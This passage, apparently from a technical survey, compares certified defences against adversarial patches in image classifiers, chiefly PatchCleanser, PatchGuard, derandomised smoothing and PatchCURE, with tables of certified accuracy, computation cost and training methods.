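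Xiang and colleagues certified 63.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images. They also optimised patches against the undefended ViT and then applied PatchCleanser, which labelled 77.2% of the images correctly when the attack tried one position per image. A second attack, which tried ten positions with twice as many steps, reduced the undefended ViT's accuracy to 0%, but PatchCleanser still labelled 69.9% of the images correctly. Its robust accuracy on these images therefore lies between 63.6% and 69.9%.

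### Counting the evaluations

The first round takes 36 evaluations, and each minority mask adds as many as 36 more. The example with "fox" and "dog" has three minority masks, so it takes up to 36 + 3 × 36 = 144 evaluations. If every mask gave a different label, a program that didn't reuse earlier results would make 1,296 evaluations.

Many of these evaluations are duplicates, because the order of two masks doesn't matter. Removing the duplicates leaves only the 666 needed for the certificate. Saxena and colleagues run each of these once and use the results for both the prediction and the certificate.

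Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes at most 33.3 million evaluations, since the check can stop at the first wrong label. Zhou and colleagues report a running time of 38 to 40 hours.

An attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to slow the defence down with a patch that produces many minority labels. Xiang and colleagues also describe an alternative second round, called challenger masking, that needs less computation and would limit this. It picks one mask as the provisional winner and another that gave a different label as the challenger. The classifier then labels the image with both masks applied together. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger becomes the provisional winner; otherwise it drops out. This continues until only one label is left.

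Each comparison eliminates one mask, so there are at most 35 comparisons and 71 evaluations. A mask that hides the patch never loses on a certified image, because the classifier still gives the right label when any other mask is added. Challenger masking therefore certifies the same images as double masking. Its clean accuracy is lower because a wrong minority label can win after a single comparison, whereas double masking accepts that label only if the classifier predicts it under all 36 second masks. Xiang and colleagues kept double masking as the default because of its higher clean accuracy.

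### Choosing the number of masks

With fewer masks, each one has to be larger. The table shows the mask sizes the rule gives for a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image.

| Masks per axis | Masks in total | Mask width in pixels | Share of the image one mask hides | Evaluations to certify an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 33% | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 96 | 18% | 45 |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 13% | 136 |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | 8% | 666 |
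| 12 | 144 | 48 | 5% | 10,440 |
| 193 | 37,249 | 32 | 2% | 694 million |

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a ViT on 5,000 ImageNet images. Increasing the number of masks from four to 36 raised the share of images certified from 44.3% to 62.2%, but it also raised the time per image from 78.8 to 672.4 milliseconds. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 82.7% to 83.8%.

The ViT did surprisingly well with four masks. It gave the right label under all ten combinations for more than two fifths of the images, even though two of these masks in opposite corners hide 63% of the image.

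Certified accuracy rose quickly with the first few extra masks and then levelled off, probably because the masks stopped shrinking much. Going from four masks to 36 reduces the share of the image each mask hides from 33% to 8%, but going to 144 would only reduce it to 5%, since no mask can be smaller than the patch.

The bare ViT takes 16.7 milliseconds per image, and PatchCleanser with 36 masks takes about 40 times as long. The first round accounts for 36 evaluations, which suggests that second rounds add little work on most clean images. The masked copies within a round don't depend on each other, so a defender with several graphics processors can evaluate them at the same time.

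How often an image can be certified also depends on what it shows. Xiang and colleagues certified images with large objects more often, as one would expect, since a 32×32 patch can hide a small object completely. Results also varied between classes for reasons other than size, and they certified every hamster image but only 4% of the images of Appenzellers, a breed of dog.

### Overestimating the patch

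The defender must choose the masks before knowing the patch size. The certification check uses the masks but not the actual patch size, so masks made for a 64×64 patch certify the same images whether the patch is 64×64 or 32×32.

Xiang and colleagues tested the effect of overestimating the size of a 32×32 patch on ImageNet. They report that clean accuracy barely changed as the estimate grew to 64×64, four times the true area, while certified accuracy fell gradually from 62.1% to 46.1%. This was still above the 26.0% that PatchGuard certified with a correct estimate.

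With masks for a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was still above 80%, but its certified accuracy was only 20.5%. Masks for a 192×192 patch hide more than three quarters of the image, and with them PatchCleanser did no better than guessing.

### Other shapes and more than one patch

The proof only requires that some mask hides everything the attacker changed. It applies to other shapes if the defender adds suitable masks.

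Xiang and colleagues used this to protect against any rectangle that covers at most 1% of a 224×224 image, or about 500 pixels. There are thousands of such shapes, from a 22×22 square to a line one pixel wide across the whole image. Each of them fits inside at least one of six rectangles: 5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5. For example, a patch 10 pixels high can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12×83 rectangle. The defender makes masks for each of the six rectangles and uses them all in double masking.

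On 500 ImageNet images, this certified 49.8% of them, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be a square of the same area. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 84.2% to 85.4%. Xiang and colleagues think this may be because a wrong minority label has to persist under more second masks.

For two patches, the defender treats every pair of masks as one larger mask, because some pair hides both patches. An image is then certified only if the classifier gives the right label under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks there are 82,251 such combinations, including those that repeat a mask. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of the 500 images against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, and 63.2% against a single patch covering 2%.

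### Estimating an unknown patch size

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, tried to estimate the patch size from the attacked image. They use "black-box" to mean that the defender knows neither the size nor the position of the patch. Their method, IBCD, passes the estimated size to an existing defence such as PatchCleanser.

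IBCD starts with masks that can hide a patch covering a quarter of the image. It looks for a mask under which adding any second mask leaves the label unchanged, and records that label as the true one. It then shrinks the masks and repeats the test. When no mask passes, or one passes with a different label, IBCD treats the masks as smaller than the patch and returns the previous size. To save time, it tries only the smaller masks that overlap one that passed before. For 4×4 patches on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average number of searches from 322 to 170.

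The table gives results for a ViT on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues calculated certified accuracy by running PatchCleanser once with the true patch size and once with the average estimate.

| True patch width | Average estimate | Certified, true width | Certified, estimated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| 50 | 85 | 53.2% | 31.9% |
| 70 | 107 | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| 90 | 131 | 31.7% | 15.6% |
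| 110 | 141 | 22.0% | 9.6% |

The estimates are too large partly because IBCD moves its masks 40 pixels at a time on ImageNet. By the rule for mask size, masks must then be 39 pixels wider than the patch to guarantee that one hides it. Yang and colleagues chose this stride because too few images passed the test with a stride of one.

IBCD's guarantee is weaker than PatchCleanser's because it depends on how the patch behaves. Yang and colleagues assume that the classifier gives a wrong answer whenever even one pixel of the patch is visible, and they simulated such patches in their tests. A real attacker could leave the outer part of the patch harmless while IBCD estimates the patch's size. The estimate might then be too small for PatchCleanser's proof to apply.

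The certified accuracies also don't account for the first step in estimating the patch size. That step works at every patch position only if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of the largest masks. An image that meets this condition already has a PatchCleanser certificate against any patch up to a quarter of the image, and Xiang and colleagues could certify only 20.5% of images against patches of that size. Estimating the patch size may improve the labels on some attacked images, but it doesn't certify any additional images.

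### One round of masks, or more than two

Some recent work leaves the masking procedure as it is. Saxena and colleagues change only the classifier's training, and Jacob and colleagues use double masking to protect classifiers that list several objects in one image.

CertMask is meant to make the second round unnecessary. Lyu and colleagues place the masks so that several of them, usually six, each hide the whole patch wherever it lies. If the classifier gives every masked image the same label, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. They report 75.5% certified accuracy with a ViT on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image, 13.4 percentage points more than PatchCleanser.

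CertMask's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch six times, but not that the voting rule returns the right label. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch all lead to "dog". A seventh mask hides all but a thin edge of the patch, and the classifier answers "dog" there too. "Dog" now appears seven times instead of six, so CertMask returns the majority label, which the attacker may control. This can happen even if the classifier is right under every mask on the clean image.

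The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1% unless Lyu and colleagues can prove that their rule resists such attacks. Correct labels under each mask applied alone are enough to guarantee an alert, and the 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues certified with a ViT for a defence that only raises alerts.

The saving in computation is also doubtful. CertMask's evaluations grow in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's grow with the square of that number in the worst case, but CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32×32 patch, its masks are 48 pixels wide, and Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 of them. With its usual 36 masks, PatchCleanser needs at most 666 distinct evaluations, and far fewer for most clean images.

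Zhou and colleagues' MRCert uses more masks at once than PatchCleanser, so that it can also certify some images that already contain a patch. To certify a clean image, it requires the classifier to give the right label under every combination of three masks. This is harder than with PatchCleanser's two, because three masks can hide more of the object. With 32×32 patches on ImageNet, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean images, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser.

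## What is lost if the network is not retrained?

PatchCleanser's proof holds for any classifier, including one that nobody has prepared for it. Few images may meet the proof's conditions, however, if the classifier often changes its answer when part of the image disappears. Getting the guarantee from computation at prediction time therefore doesn't by itself remove the need for training. The defences differ in what they require of the network and in what happens without special training:

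| Defence | Network | Training behind the published results | Without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Ordinary design, but small | Certified training on interval bounds | The bounds are usually too loose to certify much |
| CROWN-IBP | Ordinary design, but small | Certified training on a mixture of interval and linear bounds | The bounds are often too loose |
| Derandomised smoothing | Any network that can classify a narrow band | Ordinary loss on images with all but one random band hidden | The proof holds, but many votes are likely to be wrong |
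| PatchGuard | Small receptive fields, such as BagNet | Ordinary training, then optional training with the strongest evidence removed | The proof holds for fewer images |
| PatchCleanser | Any classifier | None required; optional training on masked images | The proof holds for fewer images |

Derandomised smoothing can in principle use any network, but Levine and Feizi's version takes six colour channels instead of three, so an existing classifier needs at least a new first layer. PatchGuard can't use an existing ResNet-50 either, because replacing its 3×3 filters with BagNet's smaller ones means learning new weights. PatchCleanser is the only defence in the table that works directly with an ordinary ResNet-50 or vision transformer and has published results both with and without extra training.

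### PatchGuard with and without extra training

Standard training only requires a BagNet to classify images correctly from the summed evidence of all regions, so the network can draw most of its evidence for "dog" from the dog's face. Robust masking removes the strongest window of evidence for each class, and a patch may erase another, so a network that relies on one region can then fail to give the correct class the highest score.

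Xiang and colleagues added a second stage of training to prevent this. After training BagNet with the ordinary classification loss, they trained it for another 20 passes over the data, each time removing the 6×6 window of features with the most evidence for the correct class. To reduce its loss, the network has to recognise the object from the remaining features. This imitates the certification check but is easier, since the check can remove two windows from the correct class.

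The table gives their results for BagNet-17, with patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and ImageNette and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, with extra stage | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, with extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.4% | 54.6% | 13.3% | 26.0% |
| ImageNette | 93.9% | 95.0% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 83.9% | 31.7% | 47.3% |

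On ImageNet, the extra stage nearly doubled certified accuracy and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Some of the gain on the other two datasets may come from training for longer, because clean accuracy rose there too and the comparison doesn't include a network given 20 more passes of ordinary training.

On ImageNet, unlike on ImageNette, most of PatchGuard's lead over Clipped BagNet comes from the extra training rather than from robust masking itself. Clipped BagNet certified 7.1% of ImageNet images, and PatchGuard led it by 19 points. Without the extra training, PatchGuard would have lost about two thirds of that lead and certified slightly fewer images than derandomised smoothing, which certified 14.0%.

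Xiang and colleagues couldn't use the same method for derandomised smoothing. To find the strongest window of evidence, they would have to classify every band of each training image, which takes hundreds of evaluations per image on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi train on only a sample of the bands, which isn't enough to locate the strongest window.

### PatchCleanser with and without masked training

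Xiang and colleagues used Cutout for PatchCleanser, a standard training method that blanks out random squares of the training images. They placed two 128×128 masks at random positions on each 224×224 image. Each mask can hide a third of the image, about four times the area of a mask that PatchCleanser uses against a 2% patch. Cutout adds little to the training time because the network still processes each image only once per pass through the training set.

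They compared networks trained with and without Cutout on six datasets. Flowers-102 contains photos of 102 kinds of flower, CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, and SVHN contains house-number digits from street photos. The patches cover 2% of the image on ImageNet, ImageNette and Flowers-102, and 2.4% on the other three. All the figures are certified accuracies.

| Dataset | ResNet, no masks in training | ResNet, Cutout | ViT, no masks in training | ViT, Cutout | ResMLP, no masks in training | ResMLP, Cutout |
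|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 62.1% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| ImageNette | 88.1% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 96.4% | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| Flowers-102 | 61.0% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 60.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 89.1% | 62.0% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 69.2% | 32.6% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 0.9% | 65.3% | 18.4% | 71.7% | 8.8% | 57.0% |

How well PatchCleanser works without retraining depends on the model and dataset. In the strongest case, a vision transformer on ImageNet, leaving out Cutout lowers performance by less than three percentage points. In the weakest, a ResNet on SVHN, PatchCleanser certified fewer than one image in a hundred without Cutout.

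Only the ImageNet results show what happens without any new training. The public weights came from training on ImageNet, so for every other dataset, Xiang and colleagues had to fine-tune the network for ten passes over the data to recognise the new classes. The columns without Cutout show the effect of leaving the masks out of that fine-tuning. A developer with a new set of classes has to train anyway, and so has little reason not to add masks.

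A classifier can have high clean accuracy even when its certified accuracy is close to zero. The ResNet with 0.9% certified accuracy on SVHN still labelled 96.6% of clean images correctly when protected by PatchCleanser. This is because PatchCleanser usually falls back on the majority label, which tends to be right if there is no patch. A developer therefore has to run the certification check on labelled images to find out whether the classifier is stable enough.

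Cutout also raised clean accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. Certified training with interval bounds, by contrast, greatly lowers clean accuracy.

The choice of network matters less after masked training, which cut the ViT's lead over the ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 38 points to 10. Xiang and colleagues attribute the ViT's advantage to its greater tolerance of missing pixels, which other researchers had already observed. Masked training can evidently give a ResNet much, but not all, of that tolerance.

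It is less clear why Cutout helped the ViT and ResMLP so little on ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of training on ImageNet. Another possibility is that random masks are no longer difficult enough to improve these networks much.

### Training on the hardest masks

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, tested harder masks. They examined the mask pairs that prevented PatchCleanser from certifying an image. Some pairs hid the object completely, so no training could help. Others left enough of the object visible for a person to recognise it, but a network trained with random Cutout still misclassified the image.

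They therefore trained the network on the pair of masks that produced the highest classification loss for each image, chosen from the sets that PatchCleanser uses for certification. For a 3% patch (39×39 pixels), the smaller set has nine masks of 100×100 pixels and the larger has 36 masks of 69×69 pixels.

Finding the worst pair exactly takes 45 evaluations per training image with nine masks and 666 with 36. Saha and colleagues replaced this search with a faster one, which they call Greedy Cutout:

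1. Apply each mask alone and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
2. Leave that mask on the image, add each of the others in turn and again keep the one with the highest loss.
3. Train the network on the image with both masks applied.

This takes 17 evaluations with nine masks and 71 with 36 masks. It can miss the worst pair, because two masks that do little harm separately may hide the object together. For example, if one mask covers a dog's head and another covers its body, the network may recognise the dog under either mask alone but not under both.

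Another version uses the large masks to narrow the search among the small ones. In each round, it tries the nine large masks, picks the worst, and then tries only the four small masks that together cover it. Two rounds take 26 evaluations, or 25 without a duplicate. The total of 26 is 42% fewer than an exact search needs with nine masks and 96% fewer than it needs with 36. The two rounds produce two training images, one with a pair of large masks and one with a pair of small masks.

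With a ViT on ImageNet, the harder masks raised certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3%. PatchCleanser's published figure for this setting was 59.0%, so the gain over the best earlier result is about three points. Saha and colleagues also report improvements over random Cutout for other datasets and network designs.

The results for nine masks may be more useful in practice. Better training raised certified accuracy from 52.5% to 57.7%, almost as high as the 58.1% that random Cutout gave with 36 masks. Better training can thus provide most of the benefit of the larger set, while the first round of prediction needs only nine evaluations per image.

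The extra computation moves to training. If computing the weight changes takes twice as long as evaluating the network, an ordinary training step takes about as long as three evaluations. Searching for the masks and then training on two images takes about as long as 31 evaluations, roughly ten times the ordinary step. Chiang and colleagues needed far more, 784 interval passes per image, to train on every patch location, although their networks were much smaller.

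A network trained with masks chosen for an expected patch size may also be less flexible than one trained with random masks. PatchCleanser's proof would still hold with masks for a different patch size, but the network might certify fewer images than one trained for that size.

### Why some networks need more training than others

All three inference-time defences require the network to recognise an object from an incomplete view, but some views are much less complete than others. With the usual settings on ImageNet, a band in derandomised smoothing shows about 8% of the image. The PatchGuard check can remove up to 11% of the features for the correct class. Two PatchCleanser masks leave at least 84% of the image visible.

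PatchCleanser's views are therefore much more like the whole photographs used to train ordinary classifiers. This is probably why it can work reasonably well with a network that has had no special training, whereas Levine and Feizi had to train their base classifier on bands. Li and colleagues' results with a masked autoencoder suggest that pretraining that includes partial images reduces the further training needed.

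PatchCleanser's masked images are easier for the network to classify than derandomised smoothing's bands, but its condition for certification is stricter. Derandomised smoothing can certify an image even if the network mislabels many of the bands. With 19-pixel bands and a 2% patch on ImageNet, about 160 correct votes out of 224 are enough, even if all the other votes go to the same wrong label. PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the network labels it correctly under all 666 combinations of masks. If each combination had an independent 1% chance of a wrong label, all 666 would be correct for only about one image in 800.

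The errors are not independent; if they were, PatchCleanser would certify almost nothing. They occur mostly when the masks hide important parts of the object, which several pairs of masks do on some images and none do on others. Random masks rarely match the few pairs that cause errors, which explains why training on the hardest pairs can add several points even after random Cutout.

PatchGuard's results show the same difference between average and worst-case stability. When Xiang and colleagues removed a 6×6 window of features from CIFAR-10 images at each position in turn, average accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 84.7%. But the network mislabelled 27.0% of images for at least one position, compared with 14.6% when they removed nothing. The increase was much smaller on ImageNette. They apparently measured this after the extra training stage, because the network's accuracy with negative evidence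 set to zero matches that of the finished defence with masking switched off.

The lower stability on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the larger benefit from training there. Xiang and colleagues suggest that small regions of such tiny images contain too little information for BagNet, so it relies on strong evidence from the few regions it recognises. Removing those regions then changes its prediction.

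PatchCleanser also gained most from training on the datasets with 32×32 images. The gain was largest on SVHN, probably because hiding part of a digit can make it look like another, as when an 8 with its left side covered looks much like a 3. Even so, the ResNet's rise from 0.9% to 65.3% shows that most images still contained enough information under every pair of masks, and that the network had not learned to use it before retraining.

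A blank square can also look like an object the classifier is supposed to recognise. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to recognise masks. They suggest using coloured squares in such cases and training the classifier to distinguish them from the real objects, so the classifier would need some retraining for the defence to work properly.

### How this differs from certified training

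Training on the worst pair of masks comes close to certified training. If a developer searches all the pairs and the classifier gives the right label a probability above one half under the pair with the highest loss, the probability is at least as high under every other pair, so PatchCleanser can certify the image. The loss is therefore directly related to the certificate, much as it is with interval bounds. Greedy Cutout only approximates this, because it may miss the worst pair. A poor search during training can lower the number of certified images, but it can't produce a false certificate, because the final check still tries every combination.

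Certified training has to make the network's predictions resistant to patches and also make its weights suit IBP's loose bounds. PatchCleanser's check runs the classifier on masked images, so the network only has to label those images correctly. Learning to do this also helps with ordinary photographs in which something partly hides the object, which may be why masked training usually raised clean accuracy slightly.

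Masked training can also start from a large network that someone else has already trained, and it works with standard designs.

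## Which defence certifies the most images, and at what cost?

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PatchCleanser and its close variants certify the most images of any recovery defence with a sound proof. However, with a vision transformer, PatchCleanser labels only about two ImageNet images per second, while the same network without the defence labels 192 on the same graphics processor. PatchCURE, which applies the masks inside the network, can certify nearly three quarters as many images as PatchCleanser at almost the speed of the undefended network.

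*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares its defence with eight earlier ones and times them all on an NVIDIA RTX A4000. For defences without public code, it takes the accuracy figures from the original papers.

### CIFAR-10

The defences that use vision transformers first enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 pixels. Xiang and colleagues give results for a 32×32 patch on the enlarged images. That patch would be about 4.6 pixels wide on the original image, so it is slightly easier to withstand than the standard 5×5 patch.

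| Defence | Base network | Year of result | Patch width in original pixels | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 2020 | 5 | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| IBP | Five-layer convolutional network | 2020 | 5 | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| PatchGuard | BagNet-17 | 2020 | 5 | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| Derandomised smoothing | ResNet-18 | 2020 | 5 | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard on bands | ResNet-18 | 2020 | 5 | 84.6% | 57.7% |
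| BagCert | Modified BagNet | 2021 | 5 | 86% | 60% |
| Smoothed ViT | Vision transformer | 2022 | 4.6 | 90.8% | 67.6% |
| PatchCURE, fast setting | ViT-B | 2023 | 4.6 | 95.3% | 67.6% |
| ECViT | Vision transformer | 2022 | 4.6 | 93.5% | 76.4% |
| PatchCURE, slow setting | ViT-B | 2023 | 4.6 | 97.8% | 80.5% |
| PatchCleanser | ViT-B | 2023 | 4.6 | 98.0% | 86.5% |

PatchCleanser did even better in its original 2021 tests, certifying 89.1% of images against the full 5×5 patch. The transformer in those tests had more pretraining, which probably explains the higher figure.

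The results for derandomised smoothing and for PatchGuard on bands are too close to rank. Levine and Feizi report that smoothing certified 57.6% of 5,000 test images, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues got 56.2% when they tested smoothing for comparison with PatchGuard. PatchGuard certified 57.7% using the class probabilities for each band, but 56.8% using plain votes, as smoothing does.

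IBP trails smoothing by about 27 points on CIFAR-10 but does better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Against 5×5 patches on MNIST, IBP certified 60.4% of images and smoothing 52.4%, although smoothing had higher clean accuracy (96.5% against 92.0%). IBP is restricted to small networks, but this matters less on MNIST because a small network is enough to recognise digits. The many blank bands in these images also make smoothing less effective.

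### ImageNet

The next table gives results for a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Base network | Year of result | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 2020 | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Derandomised smoothing | ResNet-50 | 2020 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert | Modified BagNet | 2021 | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | BagNet-17 | 2020 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
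| Smoothed ViT | ViT-B | 2022 | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| ViP | ViT-B | 2022 | 75.8% | 40.4% |
| ECViT | Vision transformer | 2022 | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| PatchCURE, fast setting | ViT-B | 2023 | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| PatchCURE, slow setting | ViT-B | 2023 | 82.5% | 61.6% |
| PatchCleanser | ViT-B, extra pretraining | 2021 | 83.9% | 62.1% |

IBP is missing because nobody has trained it at this scale.

Saha and colleagues' version of PatchCleanser, trained on the hardest masks, probably certifies more images than any defence in the table. In 2023 they certified 62.3% of ImageNet images against a 3% patch. Masks that hide every 3% patch (39×39 pixels) also hide every 2% patch (32×32), so the same classifier certifies at least 62.3% against a 2% patch. It would probably certify more with masks made for the smaller patch.

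The newer ImageNet results don't change this ranking. CertMask (2025) reports 75.5%, but its voting rule has no proof. MRCert (2026) reports 39.5%, well below PatchCleanser's figure.

Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the number and similarity of the classes. Against a 2% patch, PatchGuard certified 91.4% of images in a dataset of cats and dogs, 86.7% in ImageNette and 26.0% in ImageNet. When the right label only had to be among the top five, it certified 52.9% of ImageNet images. A high percentage on an easy dataset is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

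### Training time

Levine and Feizi compared training times for CIFAR-10 on the same GPU model, an NVIDIA 2080 Ti. The best IBP network took 15.4 hours to train, and the base classifier for smoothing took about 2.5 hours. On MNIST, the times were 8.4 hours and about one hour.

IBP predicts faster than smoothing because it evaluates its network once per image, while smoothing requires 32 evaluations on CIFAR-10. But IBP takes 12.9 hours longer to train, and its faster prediction makes up for this only after a long time. Smoothing could label about 7.5 million images in those 12.9 hours at the speed Levine and Feizi measured, 31 seconds per 5,000 images, assuming similar hardware. IBP's much lower accuracy is a bigger drawback than its training time.

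PatchCleanser needs no training at all if a suitable classifier already exists.

### Prediction time

Two sets of measurements cover most of the defences. For the PatchGuard paper, Xiang and colleagues used ImageNette images and one NVIDIA Tesla P100. For PatchCURE, they processed ImageNet images one at a time on an RTX A4000. They also estimated the amount of arithmetic, which doesn't depend on the processor.

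| Network or defence | Milliseconds per image, P100 (2020) | Milliseconds per image, A4000 (2023) | Billions of operations per image (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 11.8 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| BagNet-17, undefended | 12.1 | 11.3 | 15.8 |
| ViT-B, undefended | – | 7.5 | 17.6 |
| PatchGuard on BagNet-17 | 16.6 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| PatchCURE, fast setting | – | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | – | 82.7 | 216.0 |
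| PatchCleanser | – | 460.6 | 1,205.0 |
| Smoothed ViT | – | 1,577.1 | 920.8 |
| Derandomised smoothing | 387.9 | 2,476.8 | 920.9 |

PatchGuard takes little longer than an undefended network on either processor, even though BagNet-17 does almost four times as much arithmetic as ResNet-50. BagNet-17's small filters and strides leave a larger grid of features to process. A workstation processor can do much of this work in parallel, but a small chip in a camera might not be able to.

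The two smoothing defences probably took much longer on the A4000 than necessary. Derandomised smoothing took 2,476.8 milliseconds to evaluate the 224 bands of each image, or about 11 milliseconds per band, which is nearly as long as ResNet-50 takes for a whole image. Smoothed ViT took about 7 milliseconds per band, also close to the time for one ordinary evaluation. This suggests that Xiang and colleagues ran the bands one after another, which leaves much of the processor idle.

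Salman and colleagues' own timing supports this, because it works out at 57 milliseconds per image for what appears to be the same version of Smoothed ViT. Different hardware may explain part of the 27-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

The operation counts are therefore a better guide to the computational demands of Smoothed ViT and PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser needs about 30% more arithmetic than Smoothed ViT, equal to 68 evaluations of an undefended ViT-B. In the A4000 tests, it certifies 61.1% of images, compared with 38.2% for Smoothed ViT. With fewer masks, PatchCleanser needs less than a quarter of Smoothed ViT's arithmetic and still certifies 55.1%.

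### How PatchCURE trades accuracy for speed

PatchCleanser is slow because it reruns the whole network for every mask. PatchCURE runs the first part of the network once, then applies the masks to the features and reruns only the remaining layers for each mask.

PatchCURE divides the tokens into groups and, much as ECViT does with its bands, lets tokens in the early layers attend only within their group. A patch can then corrupt only the groups it touches. In the later layers, every token can use information from every other.

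ViT-B has 12 attention layers and divides a 224×224 image into 14×14 tokens, each covering 16×16 pixels. The developer chooses the group shape and the number of restricted layers, k. With k = 0, the defence applies the masks before the first attention layer, as in PatchCleanser. With k = 12, every attention layer is restricted, and the defence repeats only the final averaging and classification for each mask.

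PatchGuard's formula for the number of corrupted features gives the size of the masks. For groups two columns wide, the receptive field is 32 pixels wide and neighbouring groups are 32 pixels apart, so a 32-pixel patch can reach

⌈(32 + 32 − 1) / 32⌉ = 2 groups

out of seven. Six masks, each hiding two neighbouring groups, cover every possible position. The same calculation for the other shapes gives:

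| Group shape | Groups the patch can reach | Masks needed | Share of tokens that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 2 of 7 | 6 | 57% |
| One column | 3 of 14 | 12 | 43% |
| 2×2 tokens | 4 of 49 | 36 | 16% |

PatchCURE then uses these masks for double masking. PatchCleanser's proof still applies because one mask hides every feature that the attacker could have changed. PatchCURE certifies an image only if the remaining layers give the right label under every pair of masks.

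If double masking needs N evaluations of the later layers on average, the total cost, compared with one ordinary evaluation, is roughly

k / 12 + (1 − k / 12) × N

With two-column groups and k = 6, PatchCURE needed 4.3 times the arithmetic of ViT-B, which implies that N, the average number of evaluations per image, is about 7.7. The first round accounts for six of these, and the rest come from images that need a second round. With the same N, the formula predicts 1.56 times the arithmetic of ViT-B at k = 11, which matches the measured figure.

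These are 2023 results on ImageNet against a 2% patch. Xiang and colleagues measured the speeds on the A4000 with four images at a time.

| Group shape | Restricted layers (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Two columns | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| Two columns | 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 |
| Two columns | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
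| Two columns | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| Two columns | 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| Two columns | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| One column | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| One column | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| 2×2 tokens | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| 2×2 tokens | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The first row is the fast setting in the earlier tables, and the last row is the slow setting for ImageNet. The slow setting for CIFAR-10 used 2×2 groups with k = 3.

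Changing k alone has little effect on certified accuracy. Going from 12 restricted layers to none makes the two-column version almost ten times slower and raises its certified accuracy by only 3.6 points. Smaller groups help more, because two masks then hide much less of the image. At k = 0, replacing two-column groups with 2×2 groups adds 13.8 points.

With all 12 layers restricted, small groups no longer help much. The masks hide less, but each token can only use information from a 32×32-pixel region until the final averaging, so clean accuracy falls to 71.3%. One-column groups are a good compromise at this speed because they certify the most images and keep clean accuracy at 76.3%.

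Xiang and colleagues' claim that PatchCURE is the best defence at every level of efficiency holds only if PatchCleanser counts as one of its settings. PatchCleanser with fewer masks labels 12.5 images per second and certifies 55.1% of them. It is faster and certifies more images than PatchCURE's one-column version at k = 0, though its clean accuracy is half a point lower. A defender with enough computing power to run it should therefore consider larger masks on the image before masks inside the network. PatchCURE's main advantage is at much higher speeds, which PatchCleanser can't reach.

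The developer trains the network with random masks on the features after layer k, so each choice of k needs its own training. A user therefore can't change k while the system is running.

Wide groups also work poorly on some datasets. With two-column groups and k = 6, PatchCURE certified 70.3% of images on CIFAR-10 but only 33.8% on SVHN's house numbers, where its clean accuracy was 95.7%. PatchCleanser had certified 71.7% on SVHN against a slightly larger patch, although its network had more pretraining. Two masks that together hide over half the width of an image can easily hide most of a digit.

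Smaller groups also hold up better against larger patches. The 2×2 version with k = 12 certified 34.9% of ImageNet images against two separate 32×32 patches, at 165 images per second.

### How much of the gain comes from the network?

The best defences in the tables also use the strongest base networks. PatchCleanser originally led derandomised smoothing by 48 points on ImageNet, but it used a vision transformer with extra pretraining, while derandomised smoothing used a ResNet-50. Several later results allow a fairer comparison.

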